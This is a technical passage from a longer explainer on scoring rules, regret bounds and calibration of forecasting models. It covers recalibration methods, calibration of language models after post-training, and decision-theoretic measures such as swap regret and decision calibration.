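The threshold weights suggest why. When the forecast p is close to the true probability q and the weight w is smooth near q, the excess loss is about w(q)(q − p)²/2. A faster rate would require an infinite weight at every probability. The log loss has infinite weight at 0 and 1, and when the true probability is 0, its excess is roughly p for small p. But its weight at 0.5 is only 4, so a bound that holds for every true probability can't have the faster rate.

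The log loss and the Brier score therefore already achieve the best possible rate, and developers must cut the excess loss to a quarter to halve the bound. In the review example, they would need an average excess Brier loss of at most 0.000025 to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 units per change.

### When regret falls faster

The square-root limit applies to the distance between forecast and truth. Regret at one fixed threshold can fall faster, particularly if few true probabilities are near that threshold.

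Suppose that every true probability is at least m away from the threshold. Any wrong action then has a regret of at least m. The excess Brier loss is at least the square of the regret, so it is at least m times the regret. This gives

average regret ≤ average excess Brier loss / m.

In the example with routine and risky changes, the true probabilities are 0.01 and 0.21 and the threshold is 0.05, so m is 0.04. With an average excess Brier loss of 0.0001, this bound is 0.05 cost units per change, while the square-root bound is 0.2.

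Zhang remarks that many practical problems have probabilities close to 0 or 1, which allows a bound of this kind for the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general version that only requires most probabilities to be away from 0.5. For the company in the example, most probabilities would have to be away from 0.05 instead, which is less plausible because probabilities close to 0 can also be close to 0.05. The company also can't check this condition directly, since it doesn't know the true probabilities.

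A developer who cares about only one decision problem can also choose a loss to suit it. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs losses for which classification regret is at most proportional to the excess loss. Bao and Takatsu explain that this bound does not contradict their theorem, because it applies to classification regret and not to the distance between forecast and truth.

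### Excess loss cannot be observed

All these bounds start from the excess loss, which depends on the unknown true probabilities. Developers can measure only the total loss, which also includes the irreducible uncertainty of the events. The forecaster who exaggerates has an expected Brier score of 0.0264, made up of an excess of 0.0009 and an irreducible 0.0255. A perfect forecaster would get the same score if every change had a true probability of about 0.027, so developers can't tell the two forecasters apart by score alone.

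The irreducible part of the loss is never negative, so the total loss is an upper limit on the excess. But this limit is rarely useful. For example, a Brier score of 0.0264 gives a regret bound of 3.2 units per change, while reviewing every change costs only 1 unit per change.

Bartlett and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts. The estimation part is the gap between the trained model and the best model in its family, and the approximation part is the gap between that best model and the true probabilities. Statisticians can often bound the estimation part from the amount of data and the complexity of the family. The size of the approximation part is usually unknown, and more data won't reduce it.

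Developers can, however, estimate the difference in excess loss between two models. If both models forecast the same events, the irreducible part cancels when we subtract one average loss from the other. The base-rate forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0027 higher than that of the forecaster who exaggerates, so its excess loss is at least 0.0027. Its actual excess loss is 0.0036, because the forecaster who exaggerates has an excess loss of 0.0009. The regret bounds need an upper limit on excess loss, but such comparisons give only a lower limit for the worse model.

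Reliability, the miscalibration term in Murphy's split, is also only a lower limit on the excess Brier loss. The excess equals reliability plus the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. For the base-rate forecaster, the whole excess of 0.0036 comes from this variance.

If the company knows its costs, it can compare the costs of decisions directly instead of using the excess loss. It needs past changes for which it knows whether there was a fault, including those it reviewed. It can then add up what each forecaster's decisions would have cost. On 1,000 changes, using the true probabilities instead of the base rate would save 320 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 81, so a sample of this size would usually be enough to detect the difference. The irreducible uncertainty cancels here too, so the difference in cost is an estimate of the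 difference in regret. The estimate applies only to a threshold of 0.05, and a company with different costs would have to repeat the calculation.

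## Does minimising a proper loss make a trained model calibrated?

Developers can't observe a model's excess loss, but they can measure one part of it, the model's miscalibration. Many expect a proper loss to remove this part without further work. Roitman writes that training on the Brier score or the log loss gives a model a direct incentive to make calibrated forecasts, with "no auxiliary calibration step required". An older edition of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the popular machine learning library scikit-learn, said that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". The current edition says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to do so.

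Minimising a proper loss makes some models calibrated but not others. Błasiok and colleagues found that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its finished forecasts would lower its expected loss. A model can fail this condition because it is too simple to make the adjustment itself, or because it has overfitted its training sample.

### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total called the logit, and converts the logit to a probability with the logistic function. Błasiok and colleagues apply the method to a single feature x. In half of the cases the event doesn't happen, and x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. In the other half it happens, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability is 0 when x is below −1 and 1 when x is above 1. Between −1 and 1, where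 half of all cases lie, it is 0.5.

The logistic regression with the lowest expected log loss forecasts approximately the logistic function of 1.45x. Its forecasts rise from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout this range. When it forecasts 0.75, the event happens only half of the time.

| Forecaster | Expected log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
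| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.12 |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | 0 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is also a logistic regression, with a weight of zero, so the family contains a perfectly calibrated model. Minimising the log loss selects the miscalibrated model instead, because it is much more informative. More data would not help, since the table already gives the values for unlimited data.

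### Calibration means that no post-processing helps

Post-processing replaces each forecast v with κ(v), where κ is a fixed function that doesn't use the model's inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function κ lowers its expected loss.

Suppose first that the model is calibrated, so the event happens in a fraction v of the cases with forecast v. Post-processing replaces v with κ(v) in all these cases, so their expected loss becomes L(v, κ(v)). Because the loss is proper, this is at least L(v, v), the expected loss without post-processing. This holds for every v, so post-processing cannot reduce the model's overall expected loss.

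Now suppose the model is not calibrated. For each forecast v, let κ(v) be the actual frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss where the two differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so the average loss falls.

In the example, κ would replace every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower one with 0 and every higher one with 1. This would reduce the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347.

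A calibrated model's loss need not be close to the lowest possible. The forecaster who gave every software change the base rate of 0.03, for example, is calibrated. Post-processing can lower a model's Brier score by at most the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition.

Some models can represent the result of any such replacement. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group one forecast, so post-processing only changes the groups' forecasts. If those forecasts minimise the expected loss, the tree is calibrated, even if the groups are poorly chosen.

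### Approximate calibration

A neural network can't be expected to represent functions with arbitrary jumps, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth corrections and approximate calibration. It uses the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

E[(y − p) η(p)]

over all functions η that take values between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the forecast does. Here E stands for the average over all cases. The function η gives positive weight to forecasts that are too low and negative weight to forecasts that are too high.

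A tiny change in the forecasts can make ECE jump, but not the smooth calibration error. Suppose half of all cases are certain to be events and the other half certain not to be. Forecasting 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead forecasts 0.51 for the events and 0.49 for the rest, ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, even though the forecasts have barely moved and become slightly more informative. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0049.

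The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score from replacing p with p + η(p), where η obeys the same restrictions and the new forecast stays between 0 and 1. The theorem is that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof follows from expanding the square. A correction η reduces the expected Brier score by

2E[(y − p) η(p)] − E[η(p)²].

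The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second can only reduce the total, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, let β be the smooth calibration error and η the function that attains it. We add the smaller correction βη(p) to each prediction p and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. Moving it can only improve the score. The reduction is then at least 2β² − β²E[η(p)²], which is at least β² because |η| never exceeds 1.

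So if smooth post-processing can reduce the loss by at most 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the gap in terms of the calibration error, so a model with a large gap can't be well calibrated. In the example with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the gap is 0.0097, just below the upper bound of 0.0098.

The logistic regression above has a smooth calibration error of only about 0.012, a tenth of its ECE. Its forecasts just below 0.81 are much too high and those just above are too low, but the smooth measure gives little weight to these errors because a function without jumps can't separate the two groups. A person who acts at a fixed threshold changes their decision abruptly there, so errors that this measure discounts can still affect decisions.

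For the log loss, the corrections have to apply to the logits. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 but the forecasts are almost 0 and almost 1, correcting the forecasts directly can reduce the log loss by an unlimited amount, although the smooth calibration error is only about 0.05. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow corrections of at most 4 to each logit, and the correction again may not change faster than the logit itself. With this definition, the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half the post-processing gap.

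### When a model can make the correction itself

The theorem does not establish which trained models have a small post-processing gap. Błasiok and colleagues give a sufficient condition with two parts. First, the developer minimises the expected Brier score plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as each layer of a neural network. Second, any smooth correction to a model in the family gives another model in the family, with at most one more unit of complexity.

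If a correction could reduce the loss by more than λ, the corrected model would have a lower total, so the original model would not have minimised it. The gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

Logistic regression doesn't meet this condition, because its logit must be linear in the features. A deep network can come closer, since a few extra layers can represent a simple correction. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of leading networks would already have added those layers if doing so noticeably lowered the loss on new data. They stress that the argument is informal, because nobody has proved that the usual training algorithms find such corrections.

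### How overfitting causes overconfidence

The results so far concern the expected loss over all cases, but training reduces the loss on a sample. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly. Its training log loss is still above zero, because it gives the correct classes probabilities below 1. Training can lower this loss by multiplying all the network's logits by a constant above 1. This changes none of its classifications, but it increases the network's confidence, including on new cases that it gets wrong.

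The table shows this for a network that correctly classifies all training examples and 90% of new cases. For simplicity, its confidence is the same for every prediction.

| Confidence | Training log loss | Log loss on new cases | Error rate on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.362 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 10% |

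The loss on new cases is lowest when the network's confidence matches its accuracy, at 0.90. Further training raises both its confidence and this loss, and at a confidence of 0.999 the network scores no better than a constant forecast of 0.5. A developer who looks only at the training loss or the error rate would see no problem.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) documented this pattern in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so developers who cared about accuracy had a reason to keep training.

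With many classes, researchers usually compare only the probability of the most likely class with how often that class is correct. By this measure, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. Guo and colleagues found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have shown that these features cause miscalibration.

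### Newer image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Two of the newest designs, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images.

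Błasiok and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger datasets. The earlier networks fit small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Newer networks train on such large datasets that the two losses are almost the same.

The measurements of Minderer and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. They compared versions of one network that first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After a simple correction for average overconfidence, the smaller model size had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. All the versions finished training on the same 1.3 million images, which may have hidden an effect. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

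### Overconfidence without an oversized model

A model can be overconfident even when it is too small to memorise its data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, found this with logistic regression in a setting that should favour it. The true probabilities follow a logistic model exactly, the features are independent and normally distributed, and there are many more examples than features.

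They proved that when the numbers of examples n and features d are both very large and their ratio is fixed, every forecast the fitted model makes above 0.5 is still too high and, by symmetry, every forecast below 0.5 is too low. When d/n is small, this overconfidence is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples halves it. The effect was clear in their simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 features.

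Estimation error in the weights can make a trained model overconfident. If the estimated weights are too large, the logits are too far from zero. If the weights are slightly wrong relative to each other, part of each logit reflects noise, and the true probability is on average closer to 0.5 than the forecast. Penalising large weights usually reduces the overconfidence, although the penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy.

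The result is more precise than the general bound, which limits calibration error to the order of the square root of the excess log loss. That bound would allow an error of order √(d/n) and doesn't determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence doesn't hold for all models, since Bai and colleagues also constructed one that is underconfident for some forecasts, using a different curve in place of the logistic function.

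### Recalibration on held-out data

Developers often correct these errors after training. They keep the model fixed, collect its forecasts on cases it didn't train on, and fit a function that adjusts these forecasts to better match the outcomes. A correction fitted to the training data would leave the forecasts too close to 0 and 1, because the model is more accurate on that data than on new cases.

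Platt scaling replaces each logit z with az + b and chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases. For the forecaster that gave 0.02 to routine changes and 0.30 to risky ones, a = 1.07 and b = −0.41 give the true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the forecasts less confident. For the overfitted network with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90, the right temperature is about 2.1. Scaling never changes which class gets the highest probability, so it doesn't affect accuracy. But it can't fully correct the forecaster who exaggerates, because the routine changes need a temperature of 0.85 and the risky ones need 0.64.

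Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked very well on image classifiers. The table gives some of their results. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.3% |
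| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

A more flexible correction can itself overfit. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which has a separate parameter for every pair of classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

A correction that is too simple may do nothing. Platt scaling and temperature scaling would leave the logistic regression on the overlapping classes unchanged, because it already has the best possible slope and constant. Isotonic regression could correct it, because it can fit any step function that never decreases. scikit-learn's developers recommend isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 held-out cases, since it overfits small samples.

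### When the cases change

Recalibration relies on future cases resembling the held-out ones. Suppose a company introduces a new coding agent, and the share of risky changes rises from 10% to 30%, raising the overall incident rate from 0.03 to 0.07. The base-rate forecaster, which was perfectly calibrated, still forecasts 0.03, while a forecaster with the true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21 remains calibrated. If the new agent also makes routine changes riskier, even that forecaster becomes miscalibrated. A post-processing function can't detect either problem, because it uses only the forecast.

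In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under such changes, known as distribution shift. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorated under shift, and that methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) also notes that temperature scaling has no mechanism for improving calibration on shifted data.

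Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures for image classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images, then tested the models on blurred, pixelated and otherwise corrupted versions. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption increased, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for older designs. It also held up better in larger models than in smaller ones. Across designs, the models that were best calibrated on ordinary images tended to be best calibrated on several sets of unusual images too.

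Good calibration on familiar data is therefore a useful sign, but it doesn't bound the error after the distribution shifts. Roitman still lists calibration under distribution shift as an open challenge in 2026.

### Pretrained language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to minimise log loss on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Many such models are trained on each text only about once. Each new batch therefore also serves as a test, so the model can't lower its loss much by memorising examples.

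Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues add in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy. They cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as part of the evidence that base models usually give calibrated probabilities for the next token.

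A single token can be the whole answer to a multiple-choice question, but the probability of an answer to an open question is spread over many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was correct.

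The post-processing argument suggests why a model could become calibrated over meanings even though no part of pretraining directly rewards it. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from all wordings of that answer would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower the loss.

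The model generates its first token before the rest of the answer, so it can make the correction only if it can already predict how likely its answer is to have each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that base models are calibrated when they can easily learn to predict these probabilities, but they have proved only weaker versions of some steps in the argument.

They tested the conjecture in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Small models were less accurate than large ones but about as well calibrated.

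Models often lost their calibration after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, both trained with the log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version was trained on example answers and then with Direct Preference Optimization, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Direct Preference Optimization trains on pairs of better and worse answers and does not use a proper loss.

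Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics questions, even in base models, but it made these models underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the same answer, the confidence is 0.6, yet on grade-school problems the most common answer was almost always right. This fits the conjecture, since a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. To test the conjecture further, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict this way were also the best calibrated.

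The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual human answer is often wrong. For the same reason, good calibration on trivia would not show that a base model can estimate the risk of a company's software changes. They also computed confidence from many sampled answers and did not test probabilities that a model writes out in words.

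## Does calibration protect someone who acts on the forecasts?

If a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, people who trust them can't improve their results by consistently replacing one action with another, whatever they stand to gain or lose. But they may still do much worse than someone with better information. If the forecasts are only approximately calibrated, this protection also depends on how the developer measured calibration.

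### Calibration and swap regret

A decision maker's swap regret is the average amount they would have saved by following the best rule of the form "whenever I chose this action, I should have chosen that one instead". The company that reviews software changes can either review a change or skip it, so there are three such rules. It could have reviewed every change it skipped, skipped every change it reviewed, or done both.

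The main theorem is that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who trusts them has any swap regret. Trusting a forecast means taking the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit the result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who published it in the 1990s.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a share v of the cases with forecast v, so the action that is best for a probability of v gives the decision maker the lowest average loss in those cases. This holds for every forecast that leads to the same action, so switching to another action in all the cases where that action was chosen can't reduce the loss.

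Now suppose the forecasts are not calibrated, so that when the forecast is some value v, the event happens with a different frequency o. To prove the theorem, we need only one decision maker with swap regret. Hu and Wu use someone who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and has a loss of (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If this person trusts the forecast, they pick v. Picking o instead would lower their average loss in these cases by (v − o)², so they have swap regret.

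The proof requires someone with many actions because a person with only two may have no swap regret even when the forecasts are miscalibrated. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event's true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Someone who benefits from acting only when the probability is above 0.3 will act on both forecasts, although they would do better not to act when the forecast is 0.4. Never acting would be worse than always acting, because the event happens half of the time overall. This person could gain only by responding differently to the two forecasts.

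### What calibration does not promise

The calibrated forecaster who gave every software change the base rate of 0.03 leads the company to review nothing. The company has no swap regret, because its only alternative, reviewing everything, would cost more. But its decision regret is 0.32 per change. Swap regret compares the company's choices only with other choices it could have made from the same forecasts, so it doesn't include the loss caused by information missing from those forecasts.

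Foster and Vohra also showed that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the events. This works even if an adversary chooses the outcomes after studying the forecaster's method, as long as the forecaster picks some forecasts at random.

A calibrated forecaster can also have its own interests. Suppose the vendor of a coding agent supplies the forecasts and wants as few reviews as possible. Out of 1,000 changes, 700 are routine, with a probability of 0.01 of causing an incident, and 300 are risky, with a probability of 0.21. The vendor forecasts 0.05 for all the routine changes and 175 of the risky ones, and 0.21 for the other 125. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the first group has 43.75 expected incidents in 875 changes, or exactly 5%. The company reviews only changes with forecasts above 0.05, so it reviews 125 changes and pays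 1,000 units. It would pay the same if it ignored the forecasts and reviewed everything, but only 440 if it had the true probabilities.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a forecaster can learn a nearly optimal strategy of this kind from past data. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies forecasters who are allowed a small calibration error. If the forecaster's payoff doesn't depend on the case itself, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones, and keep those in the middle calibrated.

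### How much protection remains when calibration is approximate?

Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the largest swap regret that any decision maker who trusts the forecasts could have, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE,

where ECE is the exact average gap between forecast and frequency, without bins.

For the upper bound, consider the cases with forecast v and frequency o. The decision maker chooses the action that is best at v, although another action may be better at o. The difference between the two actions' expected payoffs is a linear function of the probability, with slope at most 2 in absolute value because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The chosen action is at least as good as the other at v, so it is worse by at most 2|v − o| at o. Averaging over all forecasts bounds the swap regret by 2 × ECE. The lower bound comes from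 a decision maker whose loss is (a − y)². Their swap regret is the average of (v − o)², which is at least ECE².

For the company in the example, swap regret is at most 20 × ECE in its own cost units, so an ECE of 0.01 limits its swap regret to 0.2 units per change.

The actual loss is often far below this limit. Suppose a model uses 100 evenly spaced forecasts equally often, and each is 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but a company with a single threshold makes wrong decisions for at most one of the 100 forecasts. With its costs scaled to add up to 1, it loses at most 0.01 in 1% of cases, or 0.0001 on average. Hu and Wu show that CDL is close to the lower bound in examples like this. It is close to the upper bound, up to a constant factor, when all the forecasts are the same, for example when a model always forecasts 0.99 for an event that always happens.

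Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, propose a weaker standard, under which everyone who trusts the forecasts should do at least as well as they would by acting on the base rate. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall from this standard over all decision problems with bounded payoffs.

A good proper score doesn't guarantee that a user will do at least as well by following the forecasts as by acting on the base rate. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of the events happen, and a forecaster who always gives 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. Suppose a user must bet on or against each event, at odds that make it worth betting on events with a probability of at least 0.1 and against the rest. The user earns an average of 0.40 per bet by acting on the base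 rate but only 0.30 by following the forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with every bounded proper score.

The log loss is unbounded and would give this forecaster an infinite penalty, but it can also favor forecasts that lead to worse decisions. If the forecasts were 0.1 and 0.9 and still right 80% of the time, the log loss would be 0.545, compared with 0.693 for the base rate. Someone who acts when the probability is above 0.15 would still do worse with these forecasts than with the base rate, because they would not act on a forecast of 0.1, even though the event happens in 20% of those cases.

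The U-calibration error is never larger than CDL, and it can be zero even when the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. Hu and Wu give the example of a model that forecasts 0.75 whenever the event happens and 0.25 whenever it doesn't. Everyone with a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 makes perfect decisions. Everyone else acts as they would on the base rate of 0.5, so nobody does worse with the forecasts than with the base rate alone. But someone with a threshold of 0.2 acts every time, even though the event never happens when the forecast is 0.25.

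These weaker measures are also easier to keep low when forecasts come one at a time and an adversary chooses the outcomes. After T forecasts, the best methods achieve a U-calibration error proportional to 1/√T and a CDL within a logarithmic factor of that, but no method can reduce ECE that quickly.

### Why smooth calibration is not enough

Minimising a proper loss with a flexible model can make the smooth calibration error small, but swap regret can still be large. Suppose an event happens half of the time, and a model forecasts 0.49 whenever it happens and 0.51 whenever it doesn't. Someone who acts only when the forecast is above 0.5 makes the wrong choice every time. The ECE is 0.51, and the CDL is 1, its highest possible value.

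The smooth calibration error barely registers this, because the function η in E[(y − p)η(p)] can't change by more than the forecast does. The difference y − p is 0.51 in half of the cases and −0.51 in the other half, so the average is

0.255 × (η(0.49) − η(0.51)).

The two forecasts are only 0.02 apart, so the smooth calibration error is at most 0.0051. The model in the previous section made the same two forecasts but swapped which cases received which. Its error was almost the same, at 0.0049, but someone who used its forecasts with a decision threshold of 0.5 would be right every time.

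*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses the same example, but with forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, and proposes adding random noise to the forecasts before anyone acts on them. The paper's guarantee depends on the distance to calibration, which is the average amount the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. This distance is between one and two times the smooth calibration error. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, it is about 0.01, because moving every forecast to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated.

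If the distance is ε, adding noise of size √ε reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. The noise makes nearby forecasts hard to tell apart, so their opposite errors mostly cancel. With noise of size s, the remaining error is of order ε/s, and the noise itself adds error of order s. The total is smallest when s is about √ε.

For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, this means noise of about 0.1. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, someone with a threshold of 0.5 makes the right choice 45% of the time instead of never. Always taking the opposite action would raise this to 55%, so the swap regret falls from 1 to 0.10. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method that adjusts forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better rate than √ε, so at a distance of 0.0001 the guarantee is only on the order of 0.01.

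Trained models may rarely be this misleading. In the example, the true frequency jumps from 1 to 0 between two almost identical forecasts. Hartline and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the usual picture of machine learning models, which barely distinguish between forecasts that close together. If the gap between forecast and frequency changes gradually as the forecast changes, ECE is at most of the order of √ε without added noise.

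### Can anyone measure the protection?

A company cannot estimate CDL from past cases if every forecast is different. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast occurs only once in any sample, so the best replacement for it in hindsight is the outcome itself, 0 or 1. The CDL of the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, although the true CDL is zero.

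ECE has the same problem. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that ECE can be tested only for models whose forecasts are piecewise constant, which excludes logistic regression and Platt scaling. The paper proposes cutoff calibration error instead, which checks calibration over ranges of forecasts. This metric is reliable for a company that acts whenever the forecast exceeds one threshold, because the forecasts above the threshold form a single range. The protection weakens when there are more actions to choose from, because the known upper bound on swap regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

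Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the forecasts. Users round each forecast to a grid before acting, going up or down at random so that the average stays the same. For example, on a grid of 0, 0.5 and 1, a forecast of 0.49 becomes 0.5 with 98% probability and 0 otherwise. Their measure, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), is approximately the CDL of the rounded forecasts. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes the result harder to estimate, so SCDL is defined with a grid that balances the two. Someone who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most 4 × SCDL.

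The table compares the measures. The last column gives the typical error when an analyst estimates them from T calibrated forecasts, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Whom a small value protects from swap regret | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | everyone who trusts the forecasts | does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | nobody, unless they add noise or round | 1/√T |
| Cutoff calibration error | people with few actions | 1/√T |
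| Binned ECE | everyone who rounds to the bins | 1/T^(1/3) |
| SCDL | everyone who rounds to the grid | (log T)/√T |

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure that protects everyone can have an error below the order of 1/√T. In their experiments, when the best correction would have reversed the order of some forecasts, SCDL still tracked swap regret but the cutoff error did not. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it too can be estimated from samples and gives guarantees for decisions.

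### Decision calibration

No single company needs full calibration. A company with a threshold of 0.05 has no swap regret if the average forecast equals the incident rate both among the changes it reviews and among those it skips. Zhao, Kim and colleagues call this kind of condition "decision calibration" in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021).

Suppose routine changes correctly get a forecast of 0.01. The risky changes all have a true probability of 0.21, but half get a forecast of 0.15 and half get 0.27. These forecasts are not calibrated, but the errors cancel for the company because it reviews all the risky changes and their average forecast is 0.21. A company with a threshold of 0.20 isn't protected, because it reviews only the changes with a forecast of 0.27 and wrongly skips the risky ones with a forecast of 0.15.

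The guarantee holds because an action's expected cost is linear in the probability. Among the cases where the company chose a given action, the average forecast therefore gives the correct average cost of every action. The chosen action had the lowest expected cost under each forecast in the group, so it also had the lowest actual average cost. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the company can also correctly predict its total costs before it knows any outcomes. Tang and colleagues show that if the condition holds with an error of at most ε for each action, swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how strongly payoffs depend on the outcome.

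For a yes-or-no event, decision calibration at every threshold amounts to full calibration, so a developer who serves everyone needs as much data as full calibration would require. Decision calibration needs less data when there are many possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues consider a model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions. Full calibration requires the conditions to occur as often as predicted for every combination of seven probabilities. Even if the model rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 8,008 possible combinations, compared with 11 for a yes-or-no event. The number of combinations, and therefore the amount of data needed, grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

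The data needed for decision calibration for everyone choosing among at most K actions grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm searches for the division of forecasts among K actions that gives the largest average errors. It corrects the forecasts in each part by the average error there and repeats until no large errors remain.

They tested it on the skin images with 500 randomly generated decision problems, each with three actions. Recalibration greatly narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses but improved the decisions only slightly. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 40,000 images for recalibration, the gap narrowed less.

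Decision calibration can be hard to compute even when there is enough data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient when there are many outcomes, even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search in practice. Calibrating the probability of each outcome separately is easier, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that some users can still do much worse than if they had used the base rates.

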